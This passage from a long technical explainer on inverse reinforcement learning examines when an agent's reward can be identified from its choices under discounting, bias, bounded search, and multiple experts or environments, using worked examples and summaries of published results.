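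This ambiguity causes trouble for someone who wants to use the recovered reward with a different discount function. A friend of the gym-goer, for instance, might want to know what the gym-goer would do if they discounted consistently. Compare the true rewards with a rival set:

| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 11 |
| Exercising | −16 | −40 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −24 |
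| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the full plan, weights 1/(1+t) | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the full plan, γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.7 |

The rival rewards add 12 for buying and subtract 24 from whatever the person does next. When the next step gets half weight, these changes cancel, so all three kinds of agent behave as they would with the true rewards. At γ = 0.9 they don't cancel. Although both sets of rewards fit the person's behaviour perfectly, a friend using the true rewards would recommend joining and exercising, while a friend using the rival rewards would recommend going home.

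Theorem 9 generalises the example to any environment of this kind in which at least one choice affects the chance of reaching some later state before the end, as is true of nearly all environments. For every reward, there is a second one that produces the same behaviour under the agent's own discount function but different behaviour under another, if the two functions give the next step different weights relative to the current one. If the agent's relative weight also differs from γ, the second reward can be chosen so that its optimal policy under exponential discounting at γ is different too. In the gym example the next step has half the weight of the current one, so the theorem applies at every γ except 0.5.

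Theorem 8 covers discount functions that differ only at later steps, but it needs a specially built environment where the agent can either stop at once or enter a corridor through all the other states. The rival reward adds one bonus for stopping and another at the step of the corridor where the two functions disagree, with the bonuses sized so that the agent values them equally. Both theorems also apply if the agent and the observer's new planner discount exponentially at different rates.

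These results prove that every true reward has a misleading rival, but not that an IRL algorithm will pick it or that most of the rewards that fit are misleading. An observer who assumes that nobody gets a pleasure worth 11 from signing a membership form can rule out the rival in the table. But that assumption comes from knowing people, and the observer could not have learned it from even a perfect diagnosis of the person's discounting.

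### Inferring biases from a few walks to lunch

The observer in these theorems already knows how the agent discounts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tries to infer the discounting and the preferences together. One of its motivating examples is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict very accurately when this person will smoke next and still be wrong about what they value.

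Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its utilities, its beliefs, its noise level, the strength of its hyperbolic discounting and its type, which is naïve, sophisticated or non-discounting. They assign a prior probability to every combination, calculate how likely the observed actions are under each one, and update by Bayes' rule. The naïve and sophisticated types differ only in how they expect their later selves to discount. The naïve agent assumes that its later self will still measure delays from today, while the sophisticated agent assumes that its later self will measure them from the time of each later choice.

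The agents walk around a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one episode, the agent takes the shortest path to the café but turns off at a donut shop on the way. This route would be odd if the agent simply wanted a donut, since the other branch was closer to the start. Under the model, an agent that knows the area and takes this route is either very noisy or naïve. If it is naïve, it must value the café more than the donuts, because it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts on the way.

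In another episode, the agent reaches the café by a longer route that bypasses the donut shop. A sophisticated agent might do this to avoid temptation. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed and the agent may not know it, it is equally plausible under the model that the agent wanted noodles, so a single walk is not enough to distinguish a bias from a false belief.

In the most interesting test, the agent eats donuts in two episodes and takes the long route to the café in a third. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, the same episodes suggest that the agent prefers donuts, and the model can explain the trip to the café only as a random error.

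Evans and colleagues showed these three episodes to 50 people, and 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the agent preferred the café. That range includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people lean towards the café. It is better evidence against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often, under which nearly everyone should have answered donuts.

Background information strongly affected what people inferred. When 120 people had already seen the agent go to the café twice, they gave their highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people saw a single episode without that background and wrote their own explanations, which more often mentioned false beliefs or plain preferences. The model ranked the explanations similarly. However, because the agents were invented, the model could only be judged by its agreement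 with people, and Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard.

The same approach works for other limitations if someone can write them as a planning procedure. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, deals with attention. It draws on an account in which people plan with simplified models of the world because they cannot attend to everything.

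### Inferring how hard an agent thinks

An agent with consistent preferences may fail to find the best plan. In the two-prize example, an agent at A that searches only one step ahead sees a prize in S and nothing in B, so it takes the small prize. An observer who assumes unlimited search and γ = 0.9 would infer that the large prize is worth less than 1.11, although the agent values it at 3 and did not search far enough to find it.

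Noise in the choice rule doesn't describe this kind of failure well. In the usual models, the probability of a mistake depends on how much value the mistake loses, not on how hard the right choice is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) illustrate the problem in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star in one maze but to the blue star in another, where the walls make the route to the orange star harder to find but not longer. No reward would make an optimal planner treat the two mazes differently.

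One method models the agent as running a search algorithm that stops early. Each agent has its own distribution of search budgets, and the method fits these distributions together with the reward. If the algorithm improves its answer gradually and can stop at any time, trying every possible budget takes little extra computation, because a single run up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

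Jacob and colleagues first tried this on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each exit having its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The models then had to predict the agents' next actions in states left out of the fitting:

| Model | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Search of 20 steps for everyone | 16% |
| Inferred level of noise | 20% |
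| Inferred search budget | 44% |

The method recovered the search budgets almost perfectly, whereas the noise model found no significant differences between the agents. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. The method therefore recovered the agents' search budgets more accurately than their rewards, even though the simulated agents followed exactly the algorithm it assumed.

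The gains in prediction were small with human data. In one test of 46,994 rounds, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of times a player reasoned about the other player's reasoning. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour in 84.0% of rounds and the noise model in 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty instead, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

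In chess, the budget model predicted about 44.2% of human moves, compared with 43.8% for the best version of an existing method that adjusts how the search explores, and 42.1% for imitation without search. The inferred budgets seem more informative than these differences in accuracy, because they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time per move, as one would expect if they measured how much players think.

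In the chess study, however, Jacob and colleagues first trained a value function on about six million moves and then fitted the budgets with that function fixed, rather than inferring the reward and the budget together. They also assumed that every player wanted to win, which is safe in chess and allowed them to attribute differences in play to differences in effort. Where people's goals are unknown, someone who values a prize but searches only briefly can make the same choice as someone who searches for longer but doesn't value it.

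### One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

Evans and colleagues allowed a few kinds of planner, and Jacob and colleagues allowed one algorithm with different budgets. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the observer allows any planner. They defined a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. An explanation of an agent is a planner-reward pair, and it fits if the planner returns the agent's policy when given that reward.

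Their first theorem is that every reward fits every policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores its reward and always returns the observed policy. Other pairs are less blatant. In the two-prize example, all of the following fit an agent that always goes through B to L:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead with γ = 0.9 | 1 in S, 3 in L | Go through B to L |
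| Takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for all others | Copy the agent |
| Ignores its reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Looks ahead, but picks the worst plan | −1 in S, −3 in L | Go through B to T |

The reward in the second row is the log-policy reward's counterpart for an agent that never makes mistakes. The last row is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to help people by inferring their rewards. It describes the agent as perfectly incompetent at getting what it wants, so a helper who believed it would steer the agent away from both prizes.

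Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which the helper's loss is at least half the greatest possible loss. Observation cannot rule out that reward, because every reward fits the observed behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so the policy covers both the open and the closed road from B to L. A greedy planner's reward can therefore favor whichever action the agent takes in each case. Closing the road ruled out any single myopic reward over the steps from A, but it doesn't rule out a greedy planner here. All the planner-reward pairs that fit the policy make the same predictions everywhere and differ only in what the agent is taken to want.

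### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Scientists routinely choose the simplest of several theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference for simplicity doesn't rule out a planner that ignores its reward, even though it seems like it would.

The complexity of a planner-reward pair can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for any fitting pair becomes a program for the policy once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy also needs only a few more lines to produce one of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines define a planner that takes the action with the largest reward, and a reward that equals 1 whenever an action matches the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore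 within a few lines of the simplest possible explanation.

This also answers the objection that a chess player's myopic reward would take far longer to write down than the reward a planner would need. A short program can generate the myopic reward by running a chess planner and rewarding whichever move it selects. The program still contains all of the planning, which has moved from the planner into the reward.

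The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express these extra steps briefly, because someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the right planner-reward pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. An explanation that matches human judgement has to separate a person's wants from their biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the size of this effect but not the judgement that it is a bias, and people disagree about such judgements across cultures,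 within a culture and even with their own earlier answers. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a reasonable pair must contain much information that the policy lacks.

An observer cannot tell from simplicity alone whether to help the agent reach the prizes or avoid them. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes only a few more lines, so the true pair and its opposite are always about equally simple. This would hold even if people really do act by applying a planner to a reward, in which case the true pair might be the shortest way of generating their behaviour.

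Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help either. Counting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of 0 everywhere, while counting only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest could produce new ones. They also sketch a proof that penalising long running times doesn't solve the problem if planners can read the program that computes the reward.

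### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Since simplicity and observation are not enough, people must share further assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think a small number might be enough to infer the rest from data.

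Looking inside the agent may help distinguish its reward from its planner. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his behaviour that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. If Alice were a program, one could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. If she were human, one would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

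Shah and colleagues tested whether the planner could instead be learned from data under a few weak assumptions. In their motivating example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who blames this on hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, when the student actually underestimated the work. There are too many possible biases to list in advance, so Shah and colleagues wanted a method that did not need such a list.

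They assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. That excludes planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it doesn't exclude the opposite pair, since someone could be perfectly incompetent in every task. They therefore also had to assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal, and they tried each alternative.

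The method represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the observer trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed while searching for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the others. If no rewards are known, the observer learns the planner and the rewards together, while keeping the planner close to an optimal one. The demonstrators were simulated agents on small grids, where a move sometimes failed and sent them sideways. They included naïve and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them, and agents that could see only nearby rewards.

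Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network only approximated planning, and its errors outweighed the gain, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about human biases. This seems sensible, though the size of the loss is due to the neural planners of 2019 and is not inherent to learning the planner.

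Known biases can even help an observer infer rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case where a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards beyond it, while an optimistic agent takes the risk and so reveals which reward is larger.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to the impossibility result by training a model to infer reward directly from behaviour, without restricting how the behaviour may be suboptimal. As in the first method of Shah and colleagues, the training examples must pair behaviour with known rewards. For human demonstrators, someone has to supply those rewards, perhaps by paying people for a particular result. The observer must then assume that people plan the same way when they aren't paid. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, because people may well have different biases in different tasks.

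## What myopic and far-sighted demonstrators reveal

An observer who knows exactly how an agent plans, including its discount factor, must still infer the reward from the agent's choices. A myopic demonstrator reveals more about the reward than a far-sighted one if the reward can depend on the action, but less, and usually nothing, if the reward depends only on the state.

### Rewards that depend on the action

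Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues leaves the observer free to choose one number per state, the value v(s), at every discount factor. By that count all demonstrators are equally hard to read, but the free numbers have different effects. To see this, take the formula for the reward of action a and subtract the formula for another action a′ in the same state. With a weight of 1 on randomness, the result is

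r(s,a) − r(s,a′) = log(π(a|s) ÷ π(a′|s)) − γ × (expected v after a − expected v after a′)

At γ = 0 the last term disappears, so the observer learns exactly how much more the agent likes one action than another, without knowing where the actions lead. The free number only shifts all the rewards in a state by the same amount. A myopic shopper's purchases would show how much she prefers tea to coffee in a café and beer to wine in a pub, but not whether she prefers the café to the pub.

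When γ is above 0, the free numbers also affect the comparison between actions, and their effect grows with γ. Suppose three agents with different discount factors all choose B at A 83.0% of the time, which gives a logarithm of 1.589. Suppose also that the observer assumes B and S differ in value by at most 3.

| Discount factor | How much more the agent likes the step to B than the step to S |
|---|---|
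| γ = 0 | exactly 1.589 |
| γ = 0.3 | between 0.689 and 2.489 |
| γ = 0.9 | between −1.111 and 4.289 |

With γ = 0.3, the observer can still be sure that the agent prefers moving to B, but with γ = 0.9, the agent may prefer moving to S and go to B only for later rewards.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, both actions earn the same immediate reward, so the left-hand side of the formula is 0. What remains is

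log(π(a|s) ÷ π(a′|s)) = γ × (expected v after a − expected v after a′)

Cao and colleagues' condition for a state-only reward to exist (their Theorem 5) is based on this equation, since one set of values v must satisfy it everywhere. At γ = 0 the right-hand side is 0, so a myopic agent's choices give no information about a state-only reward.

When γ is above 0, the observer can divide by it to obtain differences in value. For the γ = 0.9 agent in the two-prize example, the choices at A show that B is worth 1.589 ÷ 0.9 = 1.765 more than S, and the choices at B show that L is worth 2.7 ÷ 0.9 = 3 more than T.

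In principle, a short-sighted agent's choices reveal the same kind of difference, but dividing by a small γ magnifies sampling error. If the observer sees 1,000 choices at B, the estimate of the gap between L and T has a standard error of about 0.14 at γ = 0.9, 0.23 at γ = 0.3 and 2.1 at γ = 0.03. The true gap is 3, so the observer learns very little at γ = 0.03.

### Linked states

The agent's choices show only how it compares states that it can choose between. Cao and colleagues call two states "1-step linked" if the agent can reach either one from the same state in one action. If x is linked with y and y with z, then x also counts as linked with z. When the outcome of every action is certain and γ is above 0, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Cao and colleagues also state their underlying result for γ = 0, but it fails there because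 every v then solves the equation.

When outcomes are random, a further condition is needed. If the only action in a state leads to one of two rooms by coin toss, the rooms are linked, but the agent never makes a choice that shows which one it prefers. Cao and colleagues therefore require at least as many actions as there are possible next states. The actions' transition probabilities must also be linearly independent, meaning that no action's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'.

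In the two-prize example, S is linked with B because the agent chooses between them at A, and L is linked with T because it chooses between them at B. No choice ties the first pair to the second, and no move leads to A at all. The following state-only rewards therefore all produce the 83.0% and the 93.7% at γ = 0.9:

| | True reward | First rival | Second rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
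| S | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| L | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Chance of taking the road from A if it leads to T instead of B | 28.9% | 2.7% | 6.3% |

In every column, S earns 1 more than B, and L earns 3 more than T. But the observer cannot tell whether the large prize is really larger than the small one. It is smaller under the first rival, while the second has no prizes at all, and the agent goes to L to put off T by one step.

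The last row shows that a state-only reward can still give wrong predictions in a new environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which also reports the disabled-ant experiment, calls a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transitions being considered. The paper proves that if the true reward is state-only and the environment meets a condition called decomposability, any state-only reward that reproduces the behaviour is disentangled for all transitions. Decomposability means that one can separate a function of the current state from a function of the next state given only their sum. The two-prize example does not meet this condition, which is why its rival rewards give wrong predictions after the diversion.

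Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward disentangled for all transitions must be state-only. This can hold only if the true reward is state-only too, since any reward is disentangled with respect to itself. Cao and colleagues add that the original decomposability condition leaves the role of actions unclear and, on some readings, is too weak to guarantee the result. They repair the condition with their linking condition.

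If the agent could wait for a step in any state, its choices would link all five states in the two-prize example. At A it would choose between A, S and B, and at B between B, L and T, so B would connect the two groups. At S and L it would choose between staying and moving to T. These choices give six comparisons, and the observer needs only four to work out how the five values differ. The other two test whether the reward depends only on the state, because they will generally disagree with the first four if it doesn't.

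Fu and colleagues tested a larger problem of this kind, with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transitions. The agent earned a reward of 1 for any action in one particular state. When restricted to state-only rewards, their method recovered the true reward up to a constant. This environment was favourable because four actions in each of 16 states give 48 comparisons for 16 values.

### Rewards on arrival

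The myopic agent's behavior reveals nothing about a state-only reward because of a timing convention. So far we have assumed that the agent collects a state's reward while in that state, one step after choosing to go there. If it instead collects the reward on arrival, in the same step as the choice, even an agent with γ = 0 takes it into account.

In the two-prize example, a myopic agent paid on arrival chooses S at A 73.1% of the time and L at B 95.3% of the time. The observer can infer that S earns 1 more than B and that L earns 3 more than T. The far-sighted agent revealed the same information, with the same gap between the two pairs.

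For an agent with γ above 0, the change of convention has the same effect as dividing every state's reward by γ. An observer who knows when the rewards arrive can correct for this, so the timing matters much less. For a myopic person, whether their behavior reveals nothing about their goals or a good deal may depend on whether the observer's model assigns reward for the current state or the next one.

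### Fixing one reward in each state

If actions can carry rewards of their own, the economists' anchors can remove the free numbers. Rearranging the reward formula for the anchor action, whose reward the observer knows in every state, gives

v(s) = known reward − log π(anchor|s) + γ × expected v after the anchor

Each state gives one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution for any γ below 1. Once the observer has v, it can compute all the other rewards with the reward formula.

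The simplest anchor is an exit that earns nothing and leads to a state worth nothing. The formula then reduces to v(s) = −log π(exit|s), so the less often people leave a state, the more it must be worth to them. If 5% of a serial's readers stop at a chapter, being at that chapter is worth 3.0, and if half of them stop, it is worth 0.69. In the two-prize example, the move from B to T is such an exit. The agent takes it 6.3% of the time, so the value of B is −log 0.063 = 2.765.

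Suppose the observer has every anchor right except that one, and wrongly assumes that the move from B to T earns 1. The inferred value of B is then 1 too high. This gives the same shaped reward as raising v(B) by 1 did earlier, with −0.9 for the step from A to B and 1 for either move from B. This reward fits the original behaviour, but if someone diverts the road out of A so that it leads to T, an observer using it would predict that the agent takes the road 14.2% of the time, when the true figure is 28.9%.

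The same mistake would do less harm with a myopic demonstrator. At γ = 0, a false anchor at B shifts both rewards at B by 1 and affects nothing else. With a far-sighted demonstrator, the error also affects the states from which the agent can reach B.

Whether an anchor is believable depends on the application. A reader who stops a serial may feel relieved or start a better one, so stopping may not have zero reward. Rawat and Rust mention a weaker restriction from van der Laan and colleagues, which requires the rewards in each state to average zero under some known policy. The observer then doesn't have to name a single neutral action, but still has to know something about each state's rewards that can't be inferred from the choices.

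### Preferring sparse or steady rewards

A more general restriction is to prefer sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. Early IRL work already included this preference. Rawat and Rust recount that Ramachandran and Amir showed that one of Ng and Russell's original methods is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a prior that favours sparse rewards.

A preference for sparse rewards does not identify the true reward in the two-prize example. The true reward is nonzero in only two states, S and L, but the second rival in the table above is also nonzero in only two, B and T. Any state-only reward that fits must be nonzero in at least two states, because S and B must have different rewards, and so must L and T. To choose between them, the observer would also have to assume that the agent seeks good things rather than flees bad ones. And if the true reward were small but present in many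 states, an observer who preferred sparsity would infer a reward concentrated in a few of them.

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use "sparsity" differently, to mean that the reward seldom changes over time. They study problems with a fixed number of steps in which the reward may differ at every step. The reward then has one free parameter for each state at each step, or 50 in a problem with five states and ten steps.

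Shehab and colleagues' method looks for a reward that fits the policy with as few changes over time as possible. It works backwards from the last step, using binary search to find the longest stretch that a single reward can explain, then starts a new stretch where that reward stops working. They prove that no other solution has fewer changes. The computing time stays manageable as the problem grows, even though finding the sparsest solution is hard in general.

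At its last step, an agent has no future to consider, so it chooses as a myopic agent would, and its choices reveal the exact differences between the rewards of its actions. If the reward is the same at every step, an observer can subtract these differences from the preferences shown by the agent's earlier choices. The remainder reflects the value of later states.

Suppose the γ = 0.9 agent in the two-prize example has only a few steps left, counting the present one. At A it chooses B 50% of the time with one step left, 43.1% with two and 83.0% with three. With two steps left it can still collect the small prize but not the large one, and with three it can collect either. A single unchanging reward explains all three percentages. An agent that isn't pursuing either prize could also produce them if its liking for the step to B changed as the deadline approached. The method of Shehab and colleagues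 would choose an unchanging reward in both cases. If the agent's tastes had been changing, the observer would wrongly conclude that it was planning, even though the inferred reward fit its choices perfectly.

Shehab and colleagues consider a second restriction, that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features. The observer doesn't know the features in advance and looks for the smallest number that can explain the behaviour. This is a matrix problem with no known efficient exact solution, so they solve an easier approximation. Again, the resulting reward fits the behaviour whether or not the true reward satisfies the restriction.

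### Why short-sighted demonstrators can be more informative

The results so far mostly concern entropy-regularised agents whose policy the observer knows exactly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares how much an observer can learn from a limited demonstration by agents with different biases, including two kinds of short-sightedness. One kind has a lower discount factor than the rational agent, which looks far ahead and never makes mistakes. The other counts rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignores all later ones.

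Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because an experimenter cannot give a real person a chosen bias, or check an inferred reward against what the person truly wants. In their first experiment, they generated 20 random problems with ten states and two actions. Three states could carry a reward, each with four possible sizes, which made 64 candidate rewards. The observer knew the agent's bias, watched between 3 and 30 steps, and updated the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. They scored the result by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward, so lower is better.

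With 30 steps, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that beat the rational agent. This comparison somewhat favors the biased agents, because Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each bias after seeing the scores. Many settings did worse than the rational agent, especially the extreme ones. This is expected for extreme short-sightedness, since agents earned their rewards for leaving certain states, whichever action they took, and an agent with γ = 0 would therefore have had no reason to prefer one action over another.

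The second experiment used a small grid with a hole and two sources of reward. The rational agent detoured around the hole towards the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looked five steps ahead went to the smaller reward if it was worth 1 but not if it was worth nothing. An observer could therefore tell from this agent's route, but not from the rational agent's, which of the two values the smaller reward had.

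The clearest figures come from a driving simulation in which a car has to merge between two others. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and had one of four rewards, which differed in features such as the weight they gave to speed. Chan and colleagues inferred the reward in two ways, with a Bayesian method and with a method that produces a single estimate.

| Planning horizon | Log loss (Bayesian) | Similarity of estimated and true reward (1 = same direction) | Normalised return from the estimated reward |
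|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

An observer who guessed among the four rewards at random would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. An observer who watched the driver planning 7 steps ahead did hardly better, because this driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. With a horizon of 3, the log loss was close to log 2, equivalent to narrowing the four rewards down to two. Drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake the car in front if their reward put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. However, the return was highest at a horizon of 5, so the most accurate estimate did not give the best driving.

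Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as possible. In some families of problems, a rational agent acts the same way under every candidate reward, while an agent with a suitable bias acts differently under each, so its behavior identifies the reward completely. Noise can have the same effect, since a noisy agent's choices also show how much better one action is than another.

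A demonstrator is most informative when its behaviour varies most with the part of the reward that the observer wants to know, so a short horizon does not always help. In the two-prize example, the choices of a rational agent with γ = 0.9 at least set a lower limit on the large prize, whereas those of an agent that sees only one step ahead reveal nothing about it. Chan and colleagues suggest asking people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might work in a simulator, but it could be dangerous outside one, since their own example of an informative demonstration involves driving off the road.

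### Measuring goal-directedness

A restriction on the reward also matters when asking whether a system has goals at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, adapt maximum causal entropy to measure how much a system's behaviour looks like pursuing a goal. They start with a given utility function, which plays the part of the reward, and find the most random policy for each level of success the system could achieve. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

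In their example, a mouse can move towards or away from a piece of cheese. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the measure treats consistently avoiding something the same as consistently pursuing it.

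When a system's utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. To avoid trivial fits, they let the utility depend on variables such as states but not on the system's own actions. Otherwise, the log-policy reward would predict any policy perfectly, and any regular habit would count as pursuing a goal. Under this restriction, an agent that uses the left of two doors into the same room 90% of the time scores 0 for that choice, because the choice doesn't affect the state. Someone who uses the left door because they like it would also score 0, so the measure misses goals that are about acting a certain way.

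Requiring utility to depend only on states excludes less when different actions lead to different states. In the two-prize example, any pair of percentages for the choices at A and B fits some utility of this kind. An agent that enjoyed the steps to B and L for their own sake, without considering the large prize, would get the same score as one that had planned the whole route.

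## Whether varied horizons and environments settle the reward

An agent that enjoys the steps to B and L can make the same choices as one that is planning to reach the large prize, but changing the discount factor affects them differently. Under the log-policy reward for the γ = 0.9 agent in the two-prize example, there is nothing to plan for, so an agent with γ = 0.3 would still choose B 83.0% of the time, compared with 51.8% under the true reward. An observer who sees two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can therefore rule out rewards that explain one agent's choices but not the other's. Observing the same reward in two environments can help in a similar way.

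### Two experts with different discount factors

Suppose the observer knows that two demonstrators, whom the IRL literature calls experts, share a reward and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities:

| Expert | Log-odds of B over S at A | Log-odds of L over T at B |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.589 | 2.7 |
| γ = 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.9 |

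At B, the log-odds are the sum of two terms. One is d, the amount by which the experts prefer the step to L over the step to T for its own sake. The other is γ times x, the amount by which L is worth more than T. The only move from either L or T leads to T, so x is simply the difference between their rewards and is the same for both experts:

2.7 = d + 0.9x

0.9 = d + 0.3x

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.8 = 0.6x, so x = 3 and d = 0. The experts go to L for the prize and take no pleasure in the step. A similar calculation at A shows that they like the steps to B and S equally. With only one expert, the observer could have chosen any d and adjusted x to fit.

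Cao and colleagues generalise this argument in their Theorem 2. By their Theorem 1, each expert's policy determines the reward once the observer knows that expert's value function. Since the experts share a reward, the two resulting formulas for r(s,a) must agree. With policies π₁ and π₂, transition probabilities p₁ and p₂, and value functions v₁ and v₂, this means

λ log(π₁(a|s) ÷ π₂(a|s)) = v₂(s) − v₁(s) + γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

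The observer knows the left-hand side, the discount factors and the transition probabilities. Each action in each state gives one linear equation, and the unknowns are the two values of each state.

If the equations have more than one solution, any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′) for every state and action

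Constant functions of the right sizes always satisfy this condition, because adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems "value-distinguishing" if the condition forces at least one of w₁ and w₂ to be constant. They prove in Theorem 2 that the behaviour of two experts in such a pair determines their shared reward up to a constant, unless no single reward fits both.

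This definition is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent condition on the system's rank, the number of independent equations. With two experts and |S| states, the system has 2|S| unknowns. The constant always leaves one degree of freedom, so two experts determine the reward up to that constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. For three experts, the rank must be 3|S| − 1.

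The two-prize example fails this test. It has ten unknown values, so the rank would have to be nine, but its seven moves give only seven equations. The second expert reduces the free values from five to three, one of which is the harmless constant. The observer can still add any amount to the rewards in both S and B, or in both L and T, without changing either expert's choices. A third discount factor wouldn't help, because these additions make no difference at any γ.

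If only the discount factor differs, the condition becomes simpler. Both experts face the same transition probabilities, so one can rearrange the equation for w₁ and w₂ to read

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)]

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same expected value after every action available in s. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts determine the reward if and only if constant functions are the only ones with this property in every state. They note that the same condition determines whether one expert is enough to identify a state-only reward, if such a reward exists. When outcomes are certain, the condition requires the agent's choices to link all the states.

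A second discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that actions carry no rewards of their own. In the two-prize example, it leaves the same freedom in the reward as that assumption did. If the experts could also wait for a step in any state, their choices would link all five states and determine every reward up to one constant. Only nine of the resulting 11 equations would be needed for this, so the other two could be used to test whether the experts share a reward. The original example has no spare equations, so for any two experts, some shared reward would fit both, even if they wanted quite different things.

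### Experts in different environments

Changing where an action leads separates its immediate reward from its consequences more directly. Suppose the observer sees the γ = 0.9 agent before and after someone diverts the road from A so that it leads to T instead of B. The log-odds of taking the road fall from 1.589 to −0.9. The reward for taking the road is unchanged, so the drop of 2.489 must equal 0.9 times the difference in value between B and T. That difference is therefore 2.765.

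This one new fact leaves other values undetermined. The observer still can't tell whether the agent wants what is in L or likes the step from B to L itself. To find out, the observer would need to see what the agent does when that move leads somewhere else.

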